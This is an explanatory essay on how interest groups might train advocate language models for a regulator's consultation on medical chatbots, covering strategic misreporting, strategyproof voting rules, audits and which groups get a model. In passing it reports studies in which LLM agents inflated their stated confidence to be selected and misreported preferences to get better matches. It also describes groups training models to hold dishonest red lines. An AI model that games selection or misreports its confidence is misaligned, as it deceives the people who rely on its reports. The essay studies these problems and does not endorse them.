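Groups may not work out how to make the gains described so far. Puppe and Rollmann tested this in a laboratory, where participants in groups of five divided a budget among three projects and each had an assigned ideal division. When the result was the average of their proposals, participants mostly proposed extreme divisions if it was easy to see that this would help them. They did so less often when the best strategy was harder to find, for instance because a participant wanted more than the others for one project and less for another. Mistakes in these harder cases could also leave everyone with a worse result.

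Language models seem to behave similarly. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had agents rank the partners they wanted and matched them under different rules. One rule, the Boston mechanism, gives priority to whoever ranked a partner first, so it rewards participants for hiding a preference for a partner they are unlikely to get. Agents that misreported under this rule often got a match they liked as much or more, and some gained at other agents' expense. Under a more complicated rule, misreporting often left the agents worse off.

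*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a more worrying result, because nobody asked the models to cheat. Agents stated their confidence in an answer, and a system selected the most confident agents. The researchers kept each agent's answer and evidence fixed and changed only the announced rewards. When agents were rewarded only for being selected, stated confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 96% of the eligible agents moved above the cutoff for selection.

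A small organisation might therefore not need a game theorist. It could describe the regulator's formula to an ordinary model and ask for training examples that would get its members the best result. Whether these examples would help depends on the combiner, since inflated demands didn't help the groups that made them in the budget discussions, where a language model wrote the draft.

### Sending a tougher delegate

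When models negotiate, a group can gain by changing what its model will accept. Economists call this strategic delegation, which means choosing a representative whose preferences differ from one's own to get a better deal. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explains why this can work. When both sides would rather agree than not, each gives way only if it expects the other not to, so a negotiator who visibly cannot give way has an advantage.

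In Schelling's example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Simply claiming that $16,000 is the limit isn't convincing. But if the buyer sends an agent whose board has authorised at most $16,000 and can't meet again for months, and the seller knows this, the seller can only accept or lose the sale. Schelling also mentions union officials who stir up their members before a wage negotiation, so that management can see the officials would lose their jobs if they settled for less than the members demand.

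A trained model could suit this tactic well. The union can fine-tune its model to refuse any package without a stated dose, then submit it on the last day, leaving no time to retrain it. The other organisations can test the refusal by making offers to the model, which gives them better evidence than an official's word. Anyone looking for a false statement in the negotiation might not find one, because the model really won't accept less. The dishonest step came earlier, when the union trained the model to hold a red line that its members don't have.

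In the last negotiation example, a package of a stated dose and a warning was worth 5 points to the union and 2 to the association. Assume that the two sides can compensate each other by conceding points on other rules, and that their models split the gain equally. With honest models, each side would get 3.5 of the 7 points, and the union would concede 1.5 points on other rules. If the union trains its model to value the package at only 1 point, the apparent gain is 3 points, or 1.5 each, so the association concedes half a point to the union. The union actually ends up with 5.5 points and the association with 1.5.

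If the association does the same and trains its model to value the package at −2, the apparent gain is 1 − 2 = −1, so the models refuse a deal that was worth 7 points. Schelling warned that this can happen when two people bargain by letter, because each may post a final offer before the other's arrives. Organisations that all submit finished models by the same deadline are in much the same position.

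The tactic also fails if the other side can bypass the agent. Schelling points out that a seller could negotiate a release with whoever holds the buyer to the promise. Similarly, if everybody knows that the union's officers can easily overrule their model, the association will ignore the model and call the officers.

### When a softer delegate does better

A model that demands more than its group needs is useful only if the others need its agreement. Suppose the regulator will adopt any package that two of the three organisations' models accept, and the civil-liberties group's model is writing the draft. It needs one partner and will choose whichever asks for less. The union actually needs concessions worth 2 points, and the association needs 3. If the union's model holds out for 4, the civil-liberties group's model will make a deal with the association's model instead, and the union will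 lose 5 points under the resulting rules. The union would have done better with an honest model. If the association then trains its model to ask for only 1 point, the union's best reply may be a model that asks for nothing, because accepting a package that falls 2 points short is better than losing 5.

Harstad (2010), in *Strategic delegation and voting rules*, combines the two incentives. A delegate who is reluctant to change anything is a better negotiator, but an enthusiastic one is more likely to join the winning coalition. Which incentive is stronger depends on the size of the majority that a proposal needs.

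Harstad (2008), an earlier version of the paper, sets out the model in full. Many districts each appoint a delegate to decide on a public project. One delegate, picked at random, forms a coalition just large enough to pass a proposal, and the coalition can tax everyone outside it up to a limit. The coalition includes the delegates who value the project most, because they need the least compensation. Within the coalition, the members who value the project most have to pay the most.

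If a proposal needs nearly everyone's support, joining the coalition is worth little, because there are few districts outside it to tax and many members to share the gains. A district then does better with a reluctant delegate, who will pay less. If a small majority is enough, the coalition can take a lot from a large minority and share it among fewer members, so districts send delegates who are keener than they are. Districts also favor keen delegates when there are only weak limits on what the majority can take. They favor more reluctant ones when alliances formed before the negotiation, because being keen then does little to help a delegate join one.

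This complicates the case for unanimity, which would protect the civil-liberties group from being outvoted on police access to records. If the districts in Harstad's model were honest, unanimity would approve exactly the projects whose benefits exceed their costs. But when districts choose delegates strategically, unanimity leads them all to send reluctant ones, who block some worthwhile projects. Harstad suggests that this fits the European Union, where the Council, which usually needs unanimity or a large majority, has a reputation for being more cautious than the Commission or the Parliament. This example only illustrates the theory, since the Council could be cautious for other reasons. The theory assumes that everyone can observe how keen each delegate is and that districts can compensate each other freely.

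The theory is consistent with the budget discussions, where less cooperative agents had more influence and nobody could exclude them. The same agents might do worse in a consultation where two organisations can reach a decision without the third.

A group choosing a human delegate has a reason to pick a representative one that may not apply to advocate models. In part of Harstad's analysis, the delegates are ministers who also make decisions at home, so a district that appoints an unusually stubborn minister gets the same stubbornness on local matters. The more local decisions the minister makes, the less the district gains by choosing someone unrepresentative. A union that elected a hardliner as general secretary would have a similar problem, but it could keep an honest model to answer its members' questions and train a second, tougher one to deal with the regulator.

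## Payments, medians and audits against dishonest training

A regulator that expects strategic fine-tuning can combine the models' answers with a rule that doesn't reward it, or inspect the models. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* looks for such a rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that people become strategic once they understand how their answers will be combined. The regulator could therefore also keep its formula secret until every group has submitted a model. But then no outsider could check the formula beforehand, and the groups would still try to guess it.

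The usual goal is a strategyproof rule, under which no participant can gain by misreporting its preferences, whatever the others do.

### Charging for influence

Sun and colleagues keep the training rule from their fine-tuning game and add a charge. Each group pays for the loss that its report causes the others:

charge to group *i* = *S*₋ᵢ(model trained without *i*) − *S*₋ᵢ(model trained with *i*).

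Here *S*₋ᵢ is the other groups' total value for a model, weighted by their sizes, minus the training penalty *D*. Economists call this kind of charge a VCG payment, after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves.

In the earlier case with two responses, group 1's true rewards were 1 and 0.5, and group 2's were 0.5 and 1. Without group 1, training would give the second response a probability of 62%. Group 2's value would be 0.81 and the penalty 0.03, giving a score of 0.78. The table shows the results when group 1 takes part and either reports honestly or claims that the second response is worthless to it.

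| Group 1's report | Group 2's value minus penalty | Charge | Group 1's true value | Left after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (1, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exaggerated (1, 0) | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

Exaggerating still gets group 1 a model it likes better, but the extra charge is larger than the gain. No group can gain by exaggerating, because after the charge it is left with its own value plus the others' score, minus an amount that its report can't affect. It therefore wants the provider to maximise the true total, which the provider will do if the group tells the truth.

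The charge also discourages exaggeration when one group cares much less than the other. In the earlier example, group 1's rewards were 1 and 0.9, and group 2's were 0.2 and 1. If group 2 is honest, pretending to care a great deal raises group 1's value by only 0.02 but increases its payment from about 0.001 to 0.12.

Sun and colleagues prove that under this rule, it is always a best strategy for a group to report honestly, including about its size. An honest group also never ends up worse off than if it had stayed out. In their Llama-2 games, group 1 had the most left after the charge when it reported honestly, in every setting.

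With the usual KL penalty, any other charge that makes honesty the best strategy differs from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. The regulator therefore can't offer a discount without paying groups that have no preference, because they are already charged nothing.

Calculating the charges exactly takes one extra training run per group, because the provider has to find out what model it would have trained without that group. Fifty organisations would therefore need 51 runs in total. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can use intermediate versions saved during the main run, which requires no extra training but loses the strict guarantee of honesty. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but can produce negative charges, meaning the provider pays the group.

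The provider also has to work with estimates of what groups want. If every estimated reward is within ε of the reported one, a group of *w* members can gain at most 2*w*ε by misreporting, or 2ε per member. In the two-response case, exaggeration gained only 0.06 even with no charge, so the bound rules out a gain of that size only if the errors are below 0.03. Actual gains may be well below the bound.

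Finally, the method requires an objective that adds up the groups' values. It doesn't work with MaxMin-RLHF, so a regulator that wanted to protect the worst-off group would need a different method.

### Who can afford to be honest?

The proof subtracts the charge directly from a group's value, which assumes that money is worth the same to every group. Suppose the regulator sets the price at £1 million per point of reward. In the two-response case, group 1 pays about £31,000 if it is honest and about £122,000 if it exaggerates.

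If group 1 is an association of drug manufacturers that would pay £10 million per point, exaggerating gains it influence worth about £610,000 for an extra £92,000, so it will exaggerate. If group 1 is a patients' association that can afford only £100,000 per point, taking part honestly costs it £31,000 for an improvement worth about £6,000 to it, so it would do better to claim that it doesn't care. The rule rewards dishonesty in both cases, and the rules for medical chatbots move toward what the manufacturers want.

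Even if all the groups were equally rich, the charge would be hard to defend in a public consultation. A group pays when its views change the outcome for others, so a civil-liberties group that objects to police access could have to pay for objecting, while a group that agreed with everyone else would pay nothing. People don't usually have to pay a regulator to consider their comments. The charge makes more sense in the setting that Sun and colleagues consider, where hospitals or company departments share the cost of training a model they will all use. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they think payments are often impractical.

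### The median on one scale

Payments aren't necessary if the groups disagree about only one number. Suppose again that the patients' association wants the chatbot to state a dose in 40% of borderline cases, the civil-liberties group wants 60% and the union wants 70%. If the regulator takes the median, the middle answer, the result is 60%.

The union can't raise the median by answering 100%, because 60% would still be the middle answer. It could lower the median by answering less than 60%, but that would move the result further from what it wants. The association has the same problem in the other direction, and the civil-liberties group already has its ideal result. When the regulator averaged the answers, the result was also 60%, but only after all three groups had misreported. With the median, they can answer truthfully, and the regulator learns what each group wants.

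Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median is strategyproof if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each group has one ideal point and likes a result less the further it is from that point in either direction. The union's preferences might not be single-peaked if it thought that a chatbot that states doses half the time would confuse people more than one that always states them or never does.

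*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) builds on Moulin's description of a family of such rules. Under these rules, the regulator adds fixed answers, called phantom voters, to the real ones and takes the median of them all. Suppose two groups want 100% and the third wants 0%. The ordinary median is 100%, so the third group gets nothing. With phantom voters at 33% and 67%, the median of 0, 33, 67, 100 and 100 is 67%, which matches the two-thirds of groups that wanted 100%. In the consultation, the same phantoms would leave the result at 60%.

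The disadvantage of a median is that it ignores how strongly a group feels. Even if the patients' association thought that anything above 50% would kill people, the result would still be 60%. Weighting the median by membership could also make the rule one-sided. The union has 200,000 of the 303,000 members, so the weighted median would always be the union's answer.

### Several features at once

A consultation about chatbots involves far more than one number. Taking a separate median for each feature of an answer, such as how fully it states the dose and how strongly it warns, can fail when features come bundled together. In the invented example below, each group gives each feature a weight, which is negative if the group dislikes the feature. The civil-liberties group dislikes warnings because they tend to come with questions about who is asking.

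| | Weight on dose | Weight on warning |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers' union | 1 | 0.3 |
| Patients' association | 0.4 | 1 |
| Civil-liberties group | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Median | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Suppose the chatbot can give only answers A and B from the earlier example. A scores ½ on both features, while B scores ¾ on the dose and 0 on the warning. By the median weights, A is worth 0.35 and B 0.30, so the regulator chooses A. The union would prefer B, which is worth 0.75 to it, compared with 0.65 for A.

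The union then pretends to dislike warnings slightly by reporting a weight of −0.2. That becomes the median weight on warnings, so A's score falls to 0.10 and the regulator switches to B. The union gains 0.10, and the association's value drops from 0.70 to 0.30.

If the chatbot could set the two features independently, anywhere from 0 to 1, the same lie would hurt the union. Honest reports would produce an answer with a full dose and a full warning, worth 1.3 to the union. The lie would remove the warning, which the union mildly likes, and produce an answer worth only 1.

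### The price of a strategyproof method

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the difficulty extends beyond medians. Their Theorem 3.5 applies when participants can have any preferences that fit the weighted-feature model. With *k* participants, every strategyproof method of learning from their comparisons then achieves, in its worst case, at most 1/*k* of the best possible average reward.

The proof treats the training method as a voting rule and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. In the version Kleine Buening and colleagues use, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

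Suppose each of the three organisations has a favourite answer worth 1 to it and nothing to the others, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to each. A rule that always follows the union picks the union's favourite, for a total value of 1, when the compromise would have given 2.97. In the worst case, such a rule achieves about a third of the possible total with three groups and 2% with fifty. A rule that always chooses between two fixed options is no safer, since both could be worthless to everyone.

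This is a worst case, and honest reporting doesn't always require such a large sacrifice. The ordinary median avoids this case by restricting the preferences groups can have, and payments avoid it by introducing money.

Kleine Buening and colleagues escape it by accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

- It estimates each participant's weights from their comparisons.
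- It works out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
- It considers every set of medians that the plausible weights could produce.
- It picks the model that does best when judged by the least favourable of those medians.

The most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per participant. Halving this maximum therefore takes four times as many comparisons.

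Besides the weighted-feature assumption, the guarantee requires a model that can set the features independently, which rules out bundles like A and B. The comparisons must also cover the best answer and every kind of answer that a lie might lead to. In the paper, participants judge pairs of answers that someone else has chosen. The regulator should choose the pairs, because a group that chose its own could leave gaps.

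The method also needs many participants to get close to the best result. Part of its shortfall, on the order of √(*d*/*k*) for *d* features and *k* participants, arises because it uses a median where the ideal would be an average. With ten features and 1,000 participants this is 0.1, but with ten features and three organisations it is 1.8, before some further factors. For three advocate models, the theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing about the quality of the result, although it still limits what they can gain by lying. The regulator would get more from the method by collecting comparisons from a thousand individual members.

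### Voting question by question

In August 2026, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues showed in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that a much simpler procedure is strategyproof under different assumptions. The regulator breaks the consultation into many questions with two possible answers each and counts only which answer each group picks. It can then follow the majority on each question, or have the chatbot give each answer in proportion to the votes it received.

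A group can't exaggerate under this rule, because it can only pick a side. If the union votes against its preferred answer to the pesticide question, it only makes that answer less likely.

Ordinary preference training approaches this rule when people's judgments are yes-or-no choices. Under the reward-model formula, a farmer who slightly prefers a stated dose might pick it in only 60% of comparisons, and can exaggerate by picking it every time. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, however slight the preference, no one can exaggerate this way. The trained model then has the same effect on everyone's welfare, on average, as one that gives each answer as often as people chose it.

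This result differs from the earlier finding that preference training works like a Borda count and rewards misreporting, apparently because the two describe different uses of the training. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the deployed model chooses between two answers at a time and keeps some of the randomness it learned. A developer that used the reward model to pick the top answer from a long list could bring the Borda problem back.

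The training questions also have to resemble the ones the chatbot will face. As with the median method, a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of fixed features. If training changes how the model represents those features, or the features leave out something people care about, the guarantee is only approximate. Wojtowicz and colleagues leave measuring that error to future work.

When each group supplies the same share of the judgments on every question, the result is equivalent to a random dictatorship, in which the regulator picks a group at random for each question and does what that group wants. This is milder than it may sound, since each of three groups gets its way a third of the time, and a single trained model can reproduce the mixture. If groups can have more complicated preferences, older theorems show that random dictatorship is the only option.

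Like the median, question-by-question voting ignores how much a group cares. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can lose almost all achievable welfare when a small group feels very strongly and a large majority weakly disagrees. Police access to records could be such a case, if the other two organisations slightly prefer to allow it.

The losses were limited in four datasets of real preferences, on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems. Most people in the kidney and food data wanted similar things and differed mainly in how much they cared. The chatbot data, from 2,387 people, is closer to the consultation. In that data, the random dictatorship left some people worse off than random answers would have, but so did ordinary preference training and a method that maximised total welfare.

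The regulator could set a minimum level of welfare for each group, an option Wojtowicz and colleagues also analyse. But it would have to rely on the groups' own reports of how badly a rule hurts them, which would probably give the groups the same incentive to exaggerate as MaxMin-RLHF does.

Strategyproofness also only covers a group acting alone. Suppose the union cares a lot about doses and slightly favours police access, while the civil-liberties group cares a lot about blocking access and slightly prefers referral. They could agree that each will vote the other's way on the question it cares less about. If the patients' association wants referral and police access, it would have won both votes without this deal but loses both with it. Some people would call this manipulation and others a fair compromise.

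### Checking a model against its members

Even a strategyproof rule only gives whoever controls a model a reason to report their own preferences, which may differ from the group's. If the union's leaders want doses in every case and its members want them in 70%, the leaders can train the model to answer 100% and still be honest about what they want. The rules above also assume that the combiner is a formula, so they offer no protection when models negotiate or a language model writes the summary. In both situations the regulator has to inspect the models.

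The most direct audit is a fresh survey. After the union submits its model, the regulator asks a random sample of members questions that the union hasn't seen. With 400 answers to a yes-or-no question, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the survey would easily expose a model that put support at 100% when it was 70%, but probably not one that put it at 74%. The survey wouldn't show whether the union had lied or made a mistake, but the regulator could correct the figure without knowing which.

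The survey should have members compare randomly chosen pairs of answers, because the most useful lies aren't always extreme. In the earlier examples, one group gained by seeming unusually accommodating and another by claiming to care about numbered lists, and a survey limited to questions about doses would have missed both lies.

Surveys have weaknesses too. Members who know what the survey is for can also exaggerate, and the union could use its newsletter to tell them how to answer. The union might also have good reasons to differ from its members, such as a conference vote after a long debate. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* points out that people's preferences may change, which makes it hard to tell a misreport from a change of mind. A survey taken soon after the union trains its model would reduce that problem.

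If the union published its training data, members and rival groups might find hundreds of invented conversations in which farmers reject every warning, or notice that the cautious resolutions from last year's conference are missing. They would be less likely to notice missing helpline calls, because outsiders have never seen the calls and the union can't publish them without exposing the callers. An independent auditor could confidentially compare the calls in the data with the full archive. The auditor would also need to repeat all or part of the training to check that the published data produced the submitted model.

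*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) found that narrow training can change a model's answers to unrelated questions. Screening the data therefore can't guarantee how a model will behave, so the regulator also has to test the finished model.

Tracing clauses to sources, as Van Mulders and colleagues did with the Flemish agreement, would catch demands that a model made up. If the union's model calls a stated dose non-negotiable, the union should be able to point to that position in a resolution. But tracing wouldn't catch an exaggeration that the union's leaders had already put into a resolution. Surveying members could catch it by asking whether they would accept a dose with a warning.

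That question could hurt an honest union, because if the regulator publishes a survey showing that most members would accept the warning, the patients' association will know exactly how far it can push. The auditor could keep the answers private and report only whether the model's red lines match them. The other organisations would then have to trust the auditor instead of the union.

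## Which groups get a model and who speaks for them

An auditor can only check the models in the pool, and somebody has to decide which groups are entitled to have one there. This decision is called recognition. In the consultation, the organic farmers want a model because they say the union has never spoken for them, and the union would probably reply that it speaks for all farmers.

### Why a vote can't settle it

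The regulator could put the request to a vote. Suppose 12,000 of the union's 200,000 members farm organically. If all the members vote, they will probably refuse, because most of them would rather farmers were represented together. If only the organic farmers vote, they will approve their own request. The three organisations already in the pool could vote instead, and two of them might welcome a split among farmers. The result depends on who votes, which is what the dispute is about, and a preliminary vote on who should vote would have the same problem.

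Political theorists call the question of who should take part in a decision the boundary problem. Arrhenius's *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* gives the example of a treaty on Northern Ireland. Voters in Northern Ireland could approve it alone, or together with voters in the rest of the United Kingdom and the Irish Republic. A unionist and an Irish nationalist would disagree about which electorate is right, even if both were committed democrats.

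Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that democratic theory can't resolve such disputes, because a method for making group decisions presupposes a group. Arrhenius replies that democracy can be either a practical method or an ideal for judging methods. Elections can't choose their own voters and shouldn't be expected to, but the ideal can include a view about who ought to have influence. If Arrhenius is right, the regulator can have democratic reasons for its list of groups even though no vote produced it.

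### Whom does a chatbot rule affect?

Arrhenius favours the all-affected principle, under which the people a decision affects should have some influence over it. Suppose the US government wants to test a nuclear weapon and asks its citizens to choose between two sites. Fallout from one would harm Americans, and fallout from the other, near the border, would harm only Mexicans. American voters choose the site near the border. If national borders determine who votes, nothing about this result is undemocratic, which suggests that borders are the wrong way to decide who votes.

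Robert Goodin defended a very broad version of the principle in a 2007 article. The effects of a decision depend on what people decide, which depends on who takes part, so nobody can list the affected people beforehand. *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) restates his solution, which is that a democracy should include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. That comes close to giving everybody in the world a vote on everything. Goodin accepts this as an ideal, though perhaps not a practical one.

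The regulator can't get a short list of groups from the all-affected principle. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one but leaves the principle unable to draw boundaries, which was its original purpose. The principle also applies to people rather than groups, and the same people can be sorted into groups in countless ways.

Goodin argues that including people with nothing at stake does no harm, because they would vote at random and not affect the outcome. This is much less likely to be true of advocate models. A group with no stake in questions about doses wouldn't train its model on them, so the model would give the base model's default answer. If that default is a referral, ten such groups would add ten votes for referral.

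Under a rival principle, people subject to a law should have a say in it. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, reconstruct this principle sympathetically but find problems with even its most credible version. The principle fits the consultation badly because a rule about medical chatbots binds the companies that run them, not the farmhand who asks one for help.

Valentini, in *Who Should Decide*, doubts that any general principle can settle who should take part in a decision. Someone's choice of whom to marry deeply affects a rejected suitor, and a university's choice of whom to hire deeply affects the job candidates, but none of them should take part in the decision. Valentini thinks being affected bears more often on how to decide than on who should decide, since the people deciding should usually take the interests of those affected into account. On this view,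 the regulator may owe farmhands careful consideration without owing them a model.

Advocate models are meant for groups that can't rely on others to consider their preferences. A regulator could therefore start with the groups whose views its own model predicts worst. It could find them by surveying the public and comparing the answers with the model's predictions, although it would still have to choose which groups to compare.

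### Five possible deciders

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to choose the groups. *Modular Pluralism* chose its six communities this way. This is quick, and the developer knows which data will make a usable model. But it favours groups that have already produced a lot of text, and the developer may have a conflict of interest. A company that sells medical chatbots, for example, has an interest in who helps write the chatbots' rules.

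A public authority has legal duties and can look for groups that haven't come forward. It may also prefer organisations it already knows, or ones that rarely cause trouble.

A panel of randomly chosen citizens would have less of a stake in the list. Leike objects that panels are too expensive to convene for millions of questions, but that matters less here because one panel could settle the whole list. But a panel can easily miss small groups. If farmers are 1% of adults, a random panel of 100 has a 37% chance of including none. Someone also has to choose the population the panel is drawn from, which raises the boundary problem again.

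The regulator could instead admit any group with enough members. A threshold is predictable and doesn't require anyone to judge a group's merits. But a threshold of 5,000 would admit the organic farmers and exclude the civil-liberties group, which has 3,000 members, regardless of how much either has at stake. It could also give large organisations a reason to split, depending on how the regulator weights each group.

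Finally, the regulator could survey the public and use software to group people who gave similar answers. The procedure by Fish and colleagues does something similar when it assigns people to the statement they rate highest. The survey approach might find a large group of cautious farmers and confident patients that no organisation represents. But the groups depend on the survey questions and on how many groups the software is set to find. A group that exists only in the data also has no officers or meetings, so nobody can approve its model or answer for it. Opinion data therefore seems more useful for finding unrepresented groups than for choosing who speaks for them.

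The political scientist Arend Lijphart distinguished between groups that the rules name in advance and groups that define themselves. Lebanon reserves parliamentary seats for named religious communities, while under proportional representation any group can win seats if enough people vote for its list. Naming groups in advance can protect a small group that would never reach a threshold, but the named groups can become outdated, and people are forced into categories they may reject, as the organic farmers do. Lijphart generally preferred to let groups define themselves. Groups drawn from opinion data fit neither type, since an analyst may put people in a group they have never heard of.

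Whichever method the regulator uses, the groups already in the pool shouldn't be able to veto new ones. In an essay in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin points out that people who have the vote tend to resist extending it, because each new voter dilutes their power. Middle-class Britons who gained the vote in 1832 were reluctant to share it with workers. The union could reasonably give evidence about whether it represents organic farmers, but it shouldn't decide the question, because it has too much to lose.

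### How US agencies fill the seats

US federal agencies have faced a similar choice. An agency normally publishes a draft rule and invites comments. Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, it can first have representatives of the affected interests negotiate the draft. The agency chooses the representatives, but outsiders can apply to take part.

The agency can begin by appointing a convener to find out who should take part. Rules reproduced by the federal environmental regulator (EPA, 2015) require the convener to identify people a proposed rule would significantly affect, including residents of rural areas. If the agency asks, the convener also finds people who are willing and qualified to represent those affected.

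Under the U.S. Code's *Publication of notice; applications for membership on committees*, the agency then publishes a list of the affected interests and a proposed representative for each. Anyone who would be significantly affected and thinks nobody on the list represents them adequately has at least 30 days to apply for a seat or nominate someone else. Applicants must:

- describe the interests they would represent
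- show that they are authorised to represent people with those interests
- promise to take part in good faith
- explain why the proposed representatives are inadequate.

A committee normally has at most 25 members and tries to reach a consensus. The person who represents the agency on matters of substance can't chair it.

The organic farmers could use this procedure. They would have to show that organic farmers had authorised them and point to decisions in which the union had ignored organic farming. The union could respond, and the regulator would have a record to base its decision on.

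The agency still has a lot of discretion. According to ACUS's *Negotiated Rulemaking Act*, a guide from the federal body that studies administrative procedure, the agency can refuse any application, and courts can't review how it sets up a committee. In one case, a group that objected to a committee's membership challenged the resulting rule. The trial court held that the Act barred the challenge. The appeals court dismissed the case for a different reason, but one of its judges wrote that the Act did not bar the challenge. A regulator that copied this system could add an independent appeal, but the appeal would have to finish before the negotiation.

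The Act's results were disappointing. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) examined its two main aims, to make rules faster and to reduce lawsuits. By the end of 1996, agencies had announced 67 negotiations. Of these, *Assessing Consensus* reports that 13 had been abandoned before consensus could develop, 19 were pending and 35 had led to final rules. Those 35 made up 0.07% of the final rules that federal agencies issued from 1983 to 1996.

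Negotiation also required more resources from agencies and participants than ordinary rulemaking did. Six of the EPA's 12 completed negotiated rules were challenged in court, a higher rate than for EPA rules in general. The sample is small, and the agency may have negotiated its most contentious rules, so this doesn't prove that negotiation caused the lawsuits. Philip Harter, a leading advocate of the procedure, disputed the findings. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, Coglianese (2001) replied that the procedure had still not delivered its promised benefits.

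A group with a seat in a negotiation may still reject the result. One of the lawsuits was brought by a group representing former makers of asbestos building products, which had a seat on the committee that negotiated a rule on asbestos in schools. Several other participants joined the case to defend the rule.

*Assessing Consensus* also describes interviews with participants in EPA rulemaking. About 85% of those in negotiated rulemaking said the benefits at least equalled the costs, compared with 76% in ordinary rulemaking, but the difference was not statistically significant. Environmental groups were significantly less satisfied with negotiation than other participants were.

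Coglianese didn't study whether agencies gave seats to the right groups. The findings suggest that a careful procedure for recognizing groups won't by itself prevent disputes. A regulator could still adopt the published list and the right to apply, since both take few resources compared with the negotiation.

### Noticing who is missing

Applications only help groups that know about the consultation. Dissent may help find other missing groups. In an experiment by Bakker and colleagues, people were more likely to dissent from a consensus statement if they had been left out of it without being told. In groups of five, the people left out rated their agreement an average of 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale than the others did (uncertainty interval 0.21 to 0.73).

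Everyone also rated the quality of the statements, and the two sets of people differed by only 0.10 points, which could be chance. People left out of a statement can therefore find it just as well written as everyone else does.

The regulator could show a draft rule to a random sample of the public and look for people who agree with it much less than others do. A group with low agreement may have been left out, or it may have been heard and lost. To find out which, the regulator could add that group's opinions, run the combiner again and see whether the group's agreement rises. The effect may be hard to detect for a small group. Bakker and colleagues left out one or two people in five, and adding farmhands to a large pool would change the result much less.

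### People in several groups, or in none

A farmer with diabetes might belong to both the union and the patients' association, and might want blunt answers as a farmer and careful ones as a patient. A weighted average would count that person twice, the overlap problem that Wu and Bodhwani raise. The regulator could avoid overlap by dividing people more finely, but the groups would soon become too small to measure reliably. If it surveyed 2,000 people and divided them into five age bands, two sexes and ten regions, each of the 100 groups would have about 20 people, and the margin of error on a yes-or-no question would be about 22 percentage points.

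A simpler solution is to ask people who belong to several organisations which one should speak for them in this consultation. That would prevent double counting, although the farmer with diabetes would have to choose between two models that each represent only part of what the farmer wants.

The farmhand who breathed in pesticide has the opposite problem, because he works on a farm but doesn't own one and may not belong to any organisation. Most people who will someday ask a chatbot about a medicine may not belong to a relevant organisation either. US law handles such interests poorly. The U.S. Code's *Determination of need for negotiated rulemaking committee* tells agencies to consider whether a rule affects "a limited number of identifiable interests". Applicants for a seat on the committee also need evidence that they are authorised to represent others, which people without an organisation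 would struggle to provide.

For these people, the regulator could pay for a model itself. It could recruit farmhands at random and pay them to judge pairs of answers. The farmhands in the sample could then elect someone to approve the model and take responsibility for it. The regulator shouldn't choose that person alone, because it would then control one of the groups it is supposed to hear.

### Hateful groups

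*Modular Pluralism* warns that somebody could use its method to represent a hateful community. Suppose a group wants medical chatbots to refuse to help immigrants. Denying the group a model would keep that demand out of the negotiation. But whoever can exclude hateful groups can also exclude critics by calling them hateful, and a ministry might be tempted to do that to a civil-liberties group that criticizes it.

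Goodin offers a narrower basis for refusal, arguing that any reason to settle questions by counting votes is also a reason not to count votes for genocide or torture. The regulator could likewise publish a short list of demands that no model may represent, such as denying emergency help because of someone's ethnicity. A group with other concerns about chatbots could still submit a model, but a group that existed only to make a forbidden demand could not.

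A model could abuse other participants in a negotiation without making a forbidden demand, so the regulator would also have to test how each model behaves and remove any that are abusive, whichever group they came from.

### Children and future people

Goodin suggests that guardians can represent people who can't act for themselves. A guardian has to know the other person's interests and be willing to act on them, and parents usually meet both conditions for young children. But parents' interests can differ from their teenagers'. A parent might want to know if their child has asked a chatbot about contraception, and the child might ask only if the answer were confidential. Teenagers can judge pairs of answers as well as adults can, so the regulator could train a separate model on their judgments.

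Guardianship works less well for people who aren't born yet. If everyone has two children, a person has 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, roughly 300 years later (Goodin gives 256, the figure for the eighth). Each of those descendants has 1,024 ancestors in the person's generation, so nobody alive today has much reason to feel especially responsible for any of them. Goodin would instead write duties to future people into law and perhaps appoint a commissioner to enforce them.

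An advocate model for future people would also be impossible to check, because the regulator can't survey people who don't exist. The model's answers would come from its developers' assumptions or the base model's default. Fixed limits, such as a ban on keeping medical conversations indefinitely, would be easier to defend. Goodin also argues that one generation's voters shouldn't bind the next, which is a reason to give chatbot rules an expiry date.

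### Who controls the model inside the group

Once the union has a model, its members face the same problem on a smaller scale. Staff may choose the training data and the leadership may approve the result, while most members don't know the model exists.

US negotiators have to show that they are authorised, and the regulator could require the same for a model. The union could have a random sample of members read the model's answers to a few hundred questions and publish their objections. The people who chose the training data shouldn't choose the questions, since they could avoid subjects the model handles badly. The conference would then vote on the version the members reviewed, and the union would need new approval if it retrained the model.

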